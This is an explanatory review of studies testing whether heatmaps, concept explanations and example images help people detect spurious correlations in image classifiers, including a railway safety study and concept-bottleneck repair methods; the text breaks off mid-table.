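Zhang and colleagues had required every number in the factorisation to be zero or more. Sixt and colleagues also had to drop this requirement, because the invertible network produces negative activations. The requirement may have been important. Zhang and colleagues had asked 157 people to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts, where guessing would give 20%. For one network, people were right 74.4% of the time with the non-negative method and 37.8% with a standard factorisation that allows negative numbers.

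But people can match a region to a concept without knowing what the network uses, so the original method might have failed the harder test too. Schüßler cites a later experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which 125 people predicted a model's output about equally well with concepts and with plain examples. Those concepts came from human labels, so the result does not depend on the factorisation.

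A better way of selecting concepts might help. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) also uses non-negative factorisation, but searches for biased concepts in images that the model got wrong. It nudges the activations of these images with a gradient step and measures how the amount of each concept changes. The resulting concepts could be more relevant to the model's mistakes, but highlighting them would still not separate an animal's colour from its shape.

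### The grid as the standard to beat

With counterfactuals, people identified 84.5% of the attributes correctly, when guessing would give 50%. This would have looked like a clear success without the grid for comparison, but people could achieve most of it by looking at the network's inputs and outputs. An explanation has to improve on this to justify the extra work, which for counterfactuals includes building a special kind of network. The evidence that counterfactuals do so is limited to leg position and colour, and people made more errors about the background when using them.

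People also find real biases by looking at examples. Sixt and colleagues mention that Twitter's photo-cropping tool favoured white people over people of colour, which users discovered from the crops. Schüßler recommends that practitioners use examples whenever possible, because they are easy to produce and work with any model.

That recommendation suits biases visible in a small set of images. The grid's poor result on colour shows that people can miss a weak tendency even when they know which attributes to check. One remedy is to test a suspected bias on new images instead of studying a fixed set. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent does this by comparing a classifier's confidence across images, proposing a bias and running further experiments before it reports one.

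Sixt and colleagues released their images, network and instructions so that others could try to beat the grid. They estimate that testing one new method against it would cost about £1,400.

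## Detecting a known fault and an unknown one

In the study with Peeky and Stretchy, Sixt and colleagues gave people a list of five attributes and asked which ones the network used. A developer with a real model may have no such list. Suppose an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and the network relies on a hospital's tag printed on some images. If a colleague has warned her about tags, the tag is a known spurious signal, and she only has to check for it. Otherwise the signal is unknown, and she has to search for it among everything an X-ray might contain.

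Two groups of researchers have studied whether explanations help people detect faults, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One found that people could usually tell whether a black border had influenced a network. The other found that people who had not been warned of a planted fault did not clearly reject the network, whichever explanation they saw.

### Following relevance through one unit

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method that is meant to show both where a network found something and what it found. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older way of making heatmaps. The older method starts with the score for a class and divides it among the units in the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Unit *i* receives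 the following share from unit *j* in the layer above:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit *j*, $a_i$ is the activation of unit *i*, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between them. The sum runs over all the units that feed into *j*, so the shares add up to $R_j$. If a unit has a relevance of 6, and two lower units contributed 2 and 1 to its value, they receive 4 and 2.

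An ordinary heatmap adds up the relevance that reaches each pixel by every route, which mixes all the features together. Concept Relevance Propagation separates them by setting the relevance of every unit but one at a chosen layer to zero, then passing only that unit's relevance down to the pixels. Suppose the score for "dog" is 10, with 7 assigned to a unit for fur and 3 to a unit for eyes. The heatmap for fur then spreads 7 over the furry parts of the picture, and the heatmap for eyes spreads 3 around the eyes. These totals also rank the units by importance.

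The method adds example images to show what a unit responds to. Researchers usually choose the images that activate a unit most strongly, but Achtibat and colleagues choose those in which the unit received the most relevance. The two sets can look very different. One unit was most active on dogs with bright fur, but its relevance was highest for the keys of pianos and xylophones. A unit can also be active and count against the answer. For example, units for round buttons responded to both laptops and remote controls, but supported only the answer "remote control".

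A person still has to look at quite a few units. In a late layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, it took an average of 58 of the 512 units to account for 85% of the relevance behind a prediction. Switching off just the 14 most relevant units reduced the network's confidence by 85%, which is good evidence that the ranking reflects what drives the output.

### A watermark on a photograph of a safe

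Achtibat and colleagues used the method on a photograph from the ImageNet class "safe". An ordinary heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the photograph had a watermark. The researchers then found the units with the most relevance in that band. The images that activated these units most strongly suggested that the units responded to white strokes. The images chosen by relevance suggested more specifically that the network used the units to detect white strokes in written characters.

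To test how much the network depended on the watermark, the researchers switched off the 20 most relevant units in the band one by one. The network's confidence in "safe" fell, but they concluded that the units were not decisive for the correct answer. So the network must also have used other features of the safe. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that many decisions by image models depend on such a mixture of relevant and spurious concepts.

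Achtibat and colleagues take the result as verification that the network works correctly on safes without watermarks, but one photograph is too little evidence. Removing the watermarks from many photographs of safes and measuring the network's accuracy on them would be more convincing.

The researchers then took one of the watermark units and searched for other classes in which it had high relevance. They found similar watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. Some were hard to see with the naked eye, which may be why nobody had removed them from the dataset. The same unit also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could damage correct predictions.

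In this case, a heatmap was enough to draw attention to the first watermark. Experts then used the information about units to go from this known fault to a list of other classes to check. But they were using their own method, so the example is weak evidence of whether other people could do the same.

### Did the black border matter?

To test their method on other people, Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks on photographs, some or all of which had a black border nine pixels wide. For one network, only the photographs in some classes had the border, so the network could use it as a clue. For the other, every photograph had the border, so it carried no information.

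The researchers recruited 125 online workers and assigned each to one of five kinds of explanation. Each person saw explanations for 14 photographs with borders, seven from each network, and had to say whether the border had influenced the prediction. The researchers had already determined the correct answers by cropping the borders and measuring the change in the class score. Cropping lowered the score by at least 20% in the photographs from the first network and changed it by less than 2% in those from the second.

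| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns. Overall, people were right 80.9% of the time with the new method, significantly more often than with any other. With ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation, they were right 56.6% of the time. This is the closest comparison because both methods pass relevance backwards in the same way. The new method then separates the relevance by unit and adds examples.

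The ratings were a poor guide to these results. People who used Integrated Gradients did hardly better than guessing but were the most confident, slightly more so than those who used the best method. The best method also received the lowest rating for clarity, although its difference from Grad-CAM could easily be due to chance. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the amount of information may have overwhelmed some participants.

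The large advantage may also come from the written labels in the new display, which showed four concepts, each with a short label. A program that describes images suggested the labels, and the researchers refined them where they thought it necessary. The other groups saw only heatmaps. If a label mentioned a border or a frame, participants could answer by reading it. The study can't distinguish the effect of the labels from that of the example images or the separate heatmaps.

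The task was also easier than it would be in practice. Participants knew exactly which feature to look for, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the results. The photographs also left out intermediate cases like the watermark, where a spurious feature helps the network without determining its answer.

### Quality testers who looked at the predictions

In the other line of research, participants had to judge the whole model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to imagine they were quality testers at a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

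Participants judged a sound model and three defective conditions: a model trained on random labels, a model that had lost the parameters of its last layer, and the sound model applied to breeds it had not been trained on. In the defective conditions, many predictions were plainly wrong, and participants rejected the models. When asked why, they mostly cited the predictions and rarely the heatmaps.

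The remaining model had a fault that was harder to spot from its predictions. The researchers had trained it on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a blue sky for chihuahuas. They also tested it on such pictures, so it presumably got most of them right. Participants were less sure about this model and did not reject it as firmly as the others.

| Heatmap | Average rating, sound model | Average rating, model relying on backgrounds |
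|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models with heatmaps. That seems too pessimistic for two of the three methods. With SmoothGrad, participants rated the model that relied on backgrounds almost two points lower than the sound one, and most said the heatmaps had not highlighted what they expected. Their training covered dog breeds and the interface, so they apparently noticed the problem without a warning. However, no group rated the models without heatmaps, and the strange backgrounds alone may have made people suspicious.

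The researchers also point out that participants could rely on the predictions because they could recognise the dogs. Someone testing a model that reads knee X-rays may not know which predictions are wrong, so she would have to rely more on the explanation.

In the same paper, the researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting from the top layer. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation that add up only positive contributions still produced nearly the same heatmaps. Achtibat and colleagues use a similar rule in Concept Relevance Propagation, so their heatmaps may also be insensitive to what the upper layers compute. Switching off units is a better test of their method because it directly measures the effect on the output.

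### Planting a hospital tag

The example of the engineer with the knee X-rays comes from a second paper by the same team, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). They asked whether explanations would alert her to the tag if nobody had mentioned it. They used knee X-rays, hand X-rays and dog photographs, and planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

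A network may ignore a planted signal, so the researchers measured each network's dependence on it. They took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the chosen class *j*, added the signal, and counted how many moved into that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x_{\text{with signal}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \ne j\big)$$

They called a network faulty if the score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and signal.

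They then computed how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that highlights only the signal, on a scale where 1 means identical. The results for the knee X-rays with a tag were as follows.

| Heatmap | Faulty network | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The researchers conclude that heatmaps can reveal a visible signal when the engineer knows about it. But the values in the columns are close, and almost the same for SmoothGrad. A heatmap that covers the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it, and the researchers warn of such false alarms. When the signal was a blurred background, the heatmaps of faulty networks matched the ideal much less well, scoring between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three datasets.

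An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. To simulate this, the researchers compared the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks on images without the signal. High similarity would mean that nothing looked amiss. For the knee X-rays, similarity was 0.32 to 0.35 with three of the four methods, which is weak on the paper's own scale. This difference does not fit well with the researchers' conclusion that the heatmaps gave no sign of the fault. The conclusion could be defended on the grounds that the engineer has no normal network for comparison, so she could not recognise the difference as a symptom.

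### Concept scores and influential training images

The second kind of explanation in the 2022 paper, TCAV, measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses. To test for hospital tags, the user collects images with tags and trains a simple classifier to separate their latent representations from those of other images. This gives a direction in the representation that stands for "tag", and TCAV measures whether moving in that direction raises the class score.

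The scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medically meaningful concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist in X-rays of the hand, they could not tell faulty networks from normal ones, so an engineer who never thinks to test for tags would see nothing unusual. Even a test for the right concept can go wrong. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that the simple classifier may rely on something that merely accompanies the concept.

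The third kind ranks the training images by their estimated influence on the network's error for a particular image. If the engineer picks an X-ray with a tag, more of the top-ranked images have tags when the network is faulty than when it is not. But she has to pick such an X-ray and notice what the top-ranked images share. A common check on these rankings is whether the most influential images belong to the same class as the one being explained. The faulty networks did better on this check, presumably because all the tagged images came from one class, so the check could give her false confidence.

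### Warned and unwarned participants

For the human study, Adebayo and colleagues returned to dog breeds. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Only some received an explicit warning about possible spurious signals. Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
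|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only concept scores brought the faulty model below the middle of the scale, and only when there was a warning. The researchers conclude that concept scores were the only method that helped with known signals, and that no method was effective for unknown ones.

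The table can also be read slightly more favourably. Unwarned participants rated the faulty model significantly lower with each explanation than without one. Those shown influential images may just have been more cautious in general, because they rated the normal model lower too. But those shown SmoothGrad or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, a distinction that participants without explanations did not make. A rating of 3 would probably not stop a company from selling the model, but it might lead someone to investigate further.

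More surprisingly, the warning did not increase this difference. When people saw concept scores, the warning lowered both models' median ratings by a point, so it may have made people more critical in general. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to rule out a modest increase in the difference.

### Does naming the suspect turn a search into a check?

The results of the two research programmes agree more than their conclusions suggest. People with heatmaps did poorly in both, even when they knew what to look for. In the border study, participants using the best of the four heatmap methods were correct 63.7% of the time, and in the 2022 study SmoothGrad did not lead warned participants to reject the faulty model. Concept-based explanations did best in both when people knew about the signal. Achtibat and colleagues did not test an unknown signal, so their results do not contradict those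 of Adebayo and colleagues on that point.

Participants in the two studies also answered different questions. Those in the border study gave a yes-or-no answer about one named feature. The warned participants in the 2022 study decided whether to recommend a model. Someone might notice a spurious signal and still think the model is good enough to recommend.

An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on tags in X-rays has less work to do. She knows to choose X-rays with tags, ask for an explanation of the right class and include "tag" among her concepts. But she still has to interpret the result correctly. Sixt and colleagues told participants in their study every suspected fault to check for, and those given concept displays still did worse than guessing.

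Once an engineer suspects a particular feature, she may not need an explanation. She can paste a tag onto X-rays that lack one and count how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that their networks were faulty this way, and Achtibat and colleagues cropped the border for the same purpose. Such a test is more reliable than a person reading a heatmap. Explanations are more useful for checking features that nobody can easily edit. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which an engineer cannot simply paste onto an image.

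Explanations can therefore contribute most to the search for an unknown fault. Such a search can succeed. In the wolf and husky experiment, most students mentioned the snow after seeing explanations, though nobody had told them about it. But snow and canyons fill much of a picture and have familiar names. A small tag may not appear in the images an engineer happens to inspect, and a slight blur is hard to notice even in images that contain it.

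### Suspects that nobody had named

Defenders of semantic explanations can reasonably reply to the 2022 results that TCAV tests only concepts someone has chosen, so it could hardly have discovered an unexpected one. Other methods extract concepts from the network or the data without a preset list, and a person reviewing those concepts may notice a possible fault that nobody had thought of.

In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, VGG-16 correctly labelled a photograph of a man standing in water as "swimming trunks", but the most relevant units responded to skin, hair and water, and none seemed to represent the trunks. When the researchers switched off the units for skin, the network's confidence fell quickly. In *BlueGlass* (2025), researchers looked at the images that most activated individual features of an object detector and came across a feature for hands that appeared to encode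 a spurious correlation.

Written concepts may be easier to scan. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a system that generates them for photographs of skin lesions. In these photographs, coloured calibration patches tend to appear next to benign lesions. The system produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture" without any information about the patches. A doctor could see at once that a sticker has nothing to do with cancer. However, the researchers already knew about the patches from earlier work, so they could recognise which phrases mattered. They did not test whether someone without this knowledge would pick out those phrases.

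A method can also fail to isolate the suspected feature. Adebayo and colleagues examined ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups them into concepts. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for current methods.

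Checking a long list of concepts produces false alarms. People in the border study blamed the border in 27.4% of the cases where it did not matter. At the same rates, someone who checked twenty suspected concepts, only one of which was a real fault, would probably catch it but would also raise about five false alarms. She would need a more reliable test to tell the real fault from the false alarms.

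Some recent methods automate parts of this work. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for concepts that an image model relies on for a class but that would rarely occur with it in unbiased data. Without human annotation, it found examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird". In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts and proposes superficial patterns that a classifier might exploit, along with short code that checks whether a text contains each one. These patterns come from the data rather than from an explanation of the classifier, so to add anything, semantic explanations have to find faults that this method would miss.

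No study has tested whether people can use Concept Relevance Propagation to find a fault they haven't been told about. Researchers could repeat the border study without mentioning the border and ask participants to describe anything wrong with the network. A comparison group should see the same photographs and predictions without explanations, since a thick black frame is easy to notice without them. A fainter signal, such as the watermark on the safe, would make the test harder and more realistic.

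## Judging whether a model uses the background: the railway experiments

To find an unknown fault in a model from example images, a person has to notice what the images share and then realise that the model should not depend on it. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) studied whether people do this. Participants saw photographs of trespassers near railway tracks and rated an AI that labelled each situation as dangerous or not.

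The German Federal Railway Authority funded the research. According to TU Dresden's *New project* (2023), it aims to find out how explanations can improve safety evaluations of AI, for example when an assessor must decide whether an autonomous train can tell a shadow from a child on the tracks. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railway companies already use explanation methods on working models, including one that recognises wayside signals.

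### What five similar images can reveal

The explanation consisted of five other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. Suppose a photograph shows a woman walking close to the tracks, with a grey shed behind her, and the AI labels it "dangerous". If the AI uses her distance from the tracks, all five photographs should show people close to the tracks. If it ignores which way she is facing, some of the people will face the tracks and others away. So the AI uses whatever stays the same across the five photographs and ignores whatever varies.

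If the grey shed appears in all five, the AI may have learned to associate danger with the shed, and it could then miss a trespasser anywhere else.

With real data, the inference is less certain. If a share *q* of all the photographs show the shed, and the AI ignores it, the chance that five independently chosen photographs all show it is $q^5$. This is about 3% if half the photographs show the shed, but 59% if nine in ten do. A viewer therefore needs to know how common the shed is in the whole collection. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that a related kind of concept explanation changed greatly when they produced it from a different set of images.

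The shed may also appear in the examples only because it often occurs alongside something the AI does use. If most photographs of people close to the tracks come from one yard, the five examples for an AI that uses only distance can still all come from that yard. Choosing the examples by relevance, as Achtibat and colleagues do, would not rule this out. To check, a developer could change the background behind the person and see whether the label changes.

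Müller and Klausing used no real AI. They assembled every explanation by hand and decided in advance which features stayed the same. This avoided the complications of the experiments with foxes and with Peeky and Stretchy, where people may have failed because the concepts were unclear or the highlights too coarse. Müller and Klausing's explanations were accurate by design, and the repeated backgrounds were easy to see.

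### Ratings of 128 explanations

The 59 participants came from a university's participant pool. A video introduced them to this kind of explanation, using the recognition of a dog as an example. It stated explicitly that example images can be too similar to show whether the AI would also recognise other images.

In each of 128 trials, participants first saw a photograph with the AI's label and said whether the label was correct. They then saw the five similar photographs and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. The researchers kept or varied each of four features: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction the person faced, the person's action, and the background. A kept feature matched the original in all five photographs, while a varied one matched in only two or three.

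| Feature | Average rating when kept | Average rating when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants sensibly gave higher ratings when the AI kept the three features that matter to danger, and the difference was largest for distance. They should have given lower ratings when it kept the background, but their ratings hardly differed, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

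An average near zero could result from two groups with opposite preferences, so Müller and Klausing also looked at each person's ratings. For 40 of the 59 people, ratings differed by less than five points between constant and varied backgrounds. Fourteen people preferred a constant background by five points or more, and five preferred a varied one by that margin.

Participants gave higher ratings when the five photographs kept the background, but only if the person's distance from the tracks varied. Yet an AI that ignores this distance and uses the scenery instead has the kind of fault that an explanation should expose. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have wanted at least something to match.

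This second result is less secure. The analysis had five factors, including whether participants agreed with the label, so it tested 31 effects and interactions. One or two of these would be expected to pass the usual significance threshold by chance, and the interaction between background and distance (p = 0.014) was not among the strongest. It is safer to conclude that participants did not reward a varied background, since they showed no significant preference for one in any combination of the other features.

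### Useful generalisation and plain error

Müller and Klausing followed up an earlier experiment with 33 people, which Müller (2025) reported in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*. The earlier task was similar, with 60 trials, but the five example images were small cut-outs, and participants also wrote down what the AI had seen and why they had chosen their rating. The experiment compared five kinds of explanation. The table gives examples for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks.

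| Kind of explanation | What the five images show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People on tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans, or in dark coats | 31.9 |

Müller had expected people to rate generalisations as highly as precise explanations, and higher than wrong actions. An AI that treats everyone on the tracks alike, whatever they are doing, seems to have learned something useful about danger, while one that mistakes a walking person for a standing one has made an error. But participants rated generalisations significantly lower than precise explanations, and no differently from wrong actions.

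The ratings are easier to defend than this comparison suggests. Someone standing on the tracks is in danger too, so the wrong action doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong label. Müller and Klausing acknowledge that actions can also affect danger, and a person might reasonably want the AI to consider them. They therefore added the background, which was clearly irrelevant because all the photographs were taken at a railway testing facility and their backgrounds differed only in surface details.

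With the irrelevant explanations, the five images shared nothing systematic except a surface feature, such as blue jeans. Participants mentioned a surface feature in only 41.9% of their written descriptions, and some wrote just "person" or "man". They rated these explanations low, but often complained that the tracks were missing. Many may therefore have noticed that something important was absent without identifying what the AI was using instead, which a developer would need to know in order to choose better training images. But Müller had asked for only a word or a short phrase, so some participants may have noticed the jeans and left them out.

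When participants commented on how closely the images matched the original, they usually complained that the match was not precise enough, and nobody complained that it was too precise. They also tended to criticise sets of images for being too varied. These complaints are natural if the system is supposed to pick out similar images, because closer matches then seem better. Unlike the later video, the instructions had not warned participants about too much similarity.

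### Which question did people answer?

Müller and Klausing suspect that participants replaced a difficult question with an easier one. Participants may have asked which features matter to danger and checked whether the images showed those correctly, instead of working out what the AI used. This would explain why they rated the relevant features sensibly but ignored the background, which doesn't matter to danger.

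An experiment with a different task supports this account. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed people sequences of railway images in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected. Participants watched a video explaining that the AI could only detect people, not judge risk. They still rated it lower when it missed people in danger, and people's position relative to the tracks influenced ratings more than any other factor tested.

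People also tend to assume that a classifier will judge an image the way they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked people to predict which of two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", a ResNet-50 had given an image. Without explanations, they were right 85.3% of the time when the network was correct, but only 32.5% when it was wrong. Someone who assumes this about the railway AI would not expect it to use the background, because she would not use it herself.

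The ratings cannot confirm any of this, because they mix several judgements. In Müller's experiment on imprecise explanations, the instructions allowed participants to consider whether the label was correct, and they evidently did. For the AI label "dangerous", their ratings averaged 44.3 when they agreed with the label but the explanation was irrelevant, and only 40.7 when they disagreed with the label but the explanation was precise.

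A participant in the 2026 study could have fully understood the explanation and still given the same rating for both backgrounds. If the label is right and the AI has used distance, direction and action, it has arguably done its job on that photograph, and its use of the background only becomes a problem on other photographs. The explanations may have added to the confusion, because the background stayed constant in half of them and varied in the other half. Someone who noticed this could reasonably have concluded that the AI did not depend much on the background.

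Researchers would learn more from two separate questions than from a rating. They could ask participants whether the AI uses the background, and then whether it would still work at another location. Participants who got the first question wrong would be unable to read the explanation, while those who got only the second wrong would not see why using the background matters. Neither railway study asked participants to predict the AI's labels on new images or to decide whether a railway should use it.

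The choice of participants also limits the results, though it's hard to say in which direction. People who train neural networks know that a constant background can be a bad sign. Train drivers know much more about danger, but they use the surroundings to judge it in real traffic, so they might see a constant background as a strength.

### Better instructions, questions and displays

Müller and Klausing doubt that telling people a constant background is bad would be enough, because their video had already warned about excessive similarity. Real cases would also be harder to spot, for instance if all five photographs showed rural areas or sunny weather but not the same scene. But the video's warning was general and illustrated with a dog. Training in which people saw an AI with constant backgrounds fail at a new location might work better, but nobody has tested it on this task.

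Asking people a more specific question can help them judge whether a model uses the background. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), online workers saw the five images that most strongly activated a unit for a given class, with heatmaps marking the important pixels, and said whether the highlighted feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. The researchers classed a feature as spurious if most workers chose a separate object or the background, and 160 of 1,160 features met this criterion. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the procedure to 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature, of which 630 counted as spurious. For 547 of these, workers confirmed that the heatmaps highlighted the same feature in a larger set of images, so five examples were usually enough to identify it.

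The workers only had to say where the feature was, and the researchers' rule determined whether the network should use it. The rule makes sense for naming objects, but it would fail on the railway photographs, where danger depends on the tracks as well as the person. A system for judging danger would need a different rule, written by someone who understands the task.

Heatmaps on the example images might also draw attention to the background. Yang and colleagues found that heatmaps helped people predict the network's errors, while well-chosen example images helped mainly when the network was right. With both heatmaps and examples, people correctly predicted 44.0% of the network's errors, up from 32.5%, but only 78.9% of its correct answers, down from 85.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0%, but two-thirds of the network's answers in this test were wrong, so the benefit could disappear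 with a more accurate network, as with Perception Visualization.

Another option is to state the concept in words, so that viewers do not have to infer it from several images. Müller suggests adding a phrase such as "being on tracks" to help people recognise a generalisation. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, developed a system that does something similar for a car's planning software, using concepts such as "close to cyclist".

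The MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a test on a private track. The car kept stopping near a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed it had detected him. The displayed concepts showed that the planning software had not detected the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have hit him. The car stopped only because its emergency brakes came on. Knowing this, the driver could slow down or take over sooner.

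This is a good example of an explanation correcting a false belief, but the fault was easy to judge once the driver knew about it, because everyone agrees that a car should detect cyclists. A label telling a railway assessor that the AI uses the scenery would save her from comparing five photographs, but she would still need to recognise that using the scenery is a fault.

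## Repairing a model from what its explanations show

An explanation can show that a model relies on the background of an image, but someone still has to correct the fault. Researchers often propose new training data without testing whether the data help, as they did when a network mistook a neon sign for a television. Some have designed models that should be easier to repair.

### Models that predict through readable parts

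A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, predicts in two stages. The first stage gives an image a score for each concept on a list, such as "hooked beak" or "beach". The second stage sees only these scores and usually adds them up with weights:

$$s_y = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_{y,i}\, c_i(x)$$

Here $c_i(x)$ is the score of concept *i* in image *x*, $w_{y,i}$ is the weight of that concept for label *y*, and $s_y$ is the label's total. Suppose "waterbird" has a weight of 2 for "hooked beak" and 3 for "beach". An image that scores 0.5 for the beak and 1 for the beach gets a total of 4, and 3 of those points come from the beach.

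A user can also correct a score. If a radiologist sees a lesion that the model missed, she can raise the score for "lesion", and the diagnosis may change. But the correction applies only to that image, and the model will make the same kind of mistake on others.

The first concept bottleneck models needed people to label the concepts in every training image. Two newer designs avoid this. The post-hoc concept bottleneck model uses CLIP to score how well an image matches each word or phrase on a list. PIP-Net learns unnamed concepts, called prototypes, from the training images. Users see each prototype as the ten image patches that activate it most strongly. If all ten show bamboo stems, the model has presumably learned to detect bamboo.

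The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong about some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. Users do not know which cases those are. For decisions with serious consequences, she wants models whose calculations people can follow. She also disputes that such models have to be less accurate, especially when the input features already mean something, such as a person's age.

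The main reply concerns data such as images, where a single pixel means little. A network must first turn the pixels into concepts, and in a concept bottleneck model this network is as hard to interpret as any other. The weighted sum is clear, but the "hooked beak" score may not measure beaks. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well simple classifiers could recognise 200 bird species, and the attributes meant to explain them, from a network's features. The median score was 65.9% for the species and 2.3% for the attributes, where 100% is perfect. A network that can hardly detect an attribute probably doesn't use it to recognise the species.

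Rudin's supporters can answer that a bad concept is at least a visible term in the sum, so a person can find and delete it.

### Why deleting a concept may not be enough

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested this kind of repair on PIP-Net and a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, places birds on artificial backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a model can do well by recognising the background. To detect this, researchers measure accuracy for each combination of bird and background and report the lowest figure, called the worst-group accuracy. The other dataset contains cats and dogs, with indoor and outdoor scenes as the misleading clue.

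The simplest repair is to set the weights of the unwanted concepts to zero. This can fail because other concepts may carry some of the same information. For example, the score for "gull-like body" might rise whenever there is sea behind the bird. The model may also have relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that it never learned to use the others. The post-hoc model used only about 10 to 30 concepts, and deleting the suspicious ones cut its worst-group accuracy on the birds from 25.8% to 13.9%. PIP-Net, which used 100 to 200 concepts, improved from 71.9% to 74.4%.

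Retraining on the same images may bring the fault back, because the background still helps the model classify them. In one example, the post-hoc model relied on "forest" and "tree" to recognise landbirds. After deletion and ordinary retraining, it relied on "bamboo" instead.

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data as well. It first scores every training image for the concepts a person has marked as unwanted, so a few judgements about concepts provide information about thousands of images.

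The program then gives each image a weight. It makes one dataset that pairs each image's scores with its real label, and another in which it has shuffled the labels. A classifier learns to tell the two datasets apart. If *η* is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled dataset, the image's weight is

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Waterbirds on land are rare in the real data and more common after shuffling, so they get a high *η*. An *η* of 0.875 gives a weight of 7. With one participant's choices, the average weight was 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 0.6 for waterbirds on water. These weights raise the effective share of waterbirds that are on land from 5% to about 39%, while the share of landbirds that are on land only falls from 95% to about 88%. The background therefore still gives some information about the label, but much less than before.

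Finally, the program alters some of the images with low weights, which are the ones that fit the bias. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that show the unwanted concepts. For the post-hoc model, it blends the photograph with a faint generated picture of such a concept. For example, it might add bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on a lake but keep the label "waterbird", which makes bamboo a less reliable sign of a landbird. The model then trains again on the weighted and altered images.

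### Six students and a language model

Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts that looked spurious to them. Each reviewed both models on both datasets. Their instructions described a model that had learned to associate wolves with snow, so they knew what kind of fault to look for.

| Worst-group accuracy | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc model, birds | Post-hoc model, cats and dogs |
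|---|---|---|---|---|
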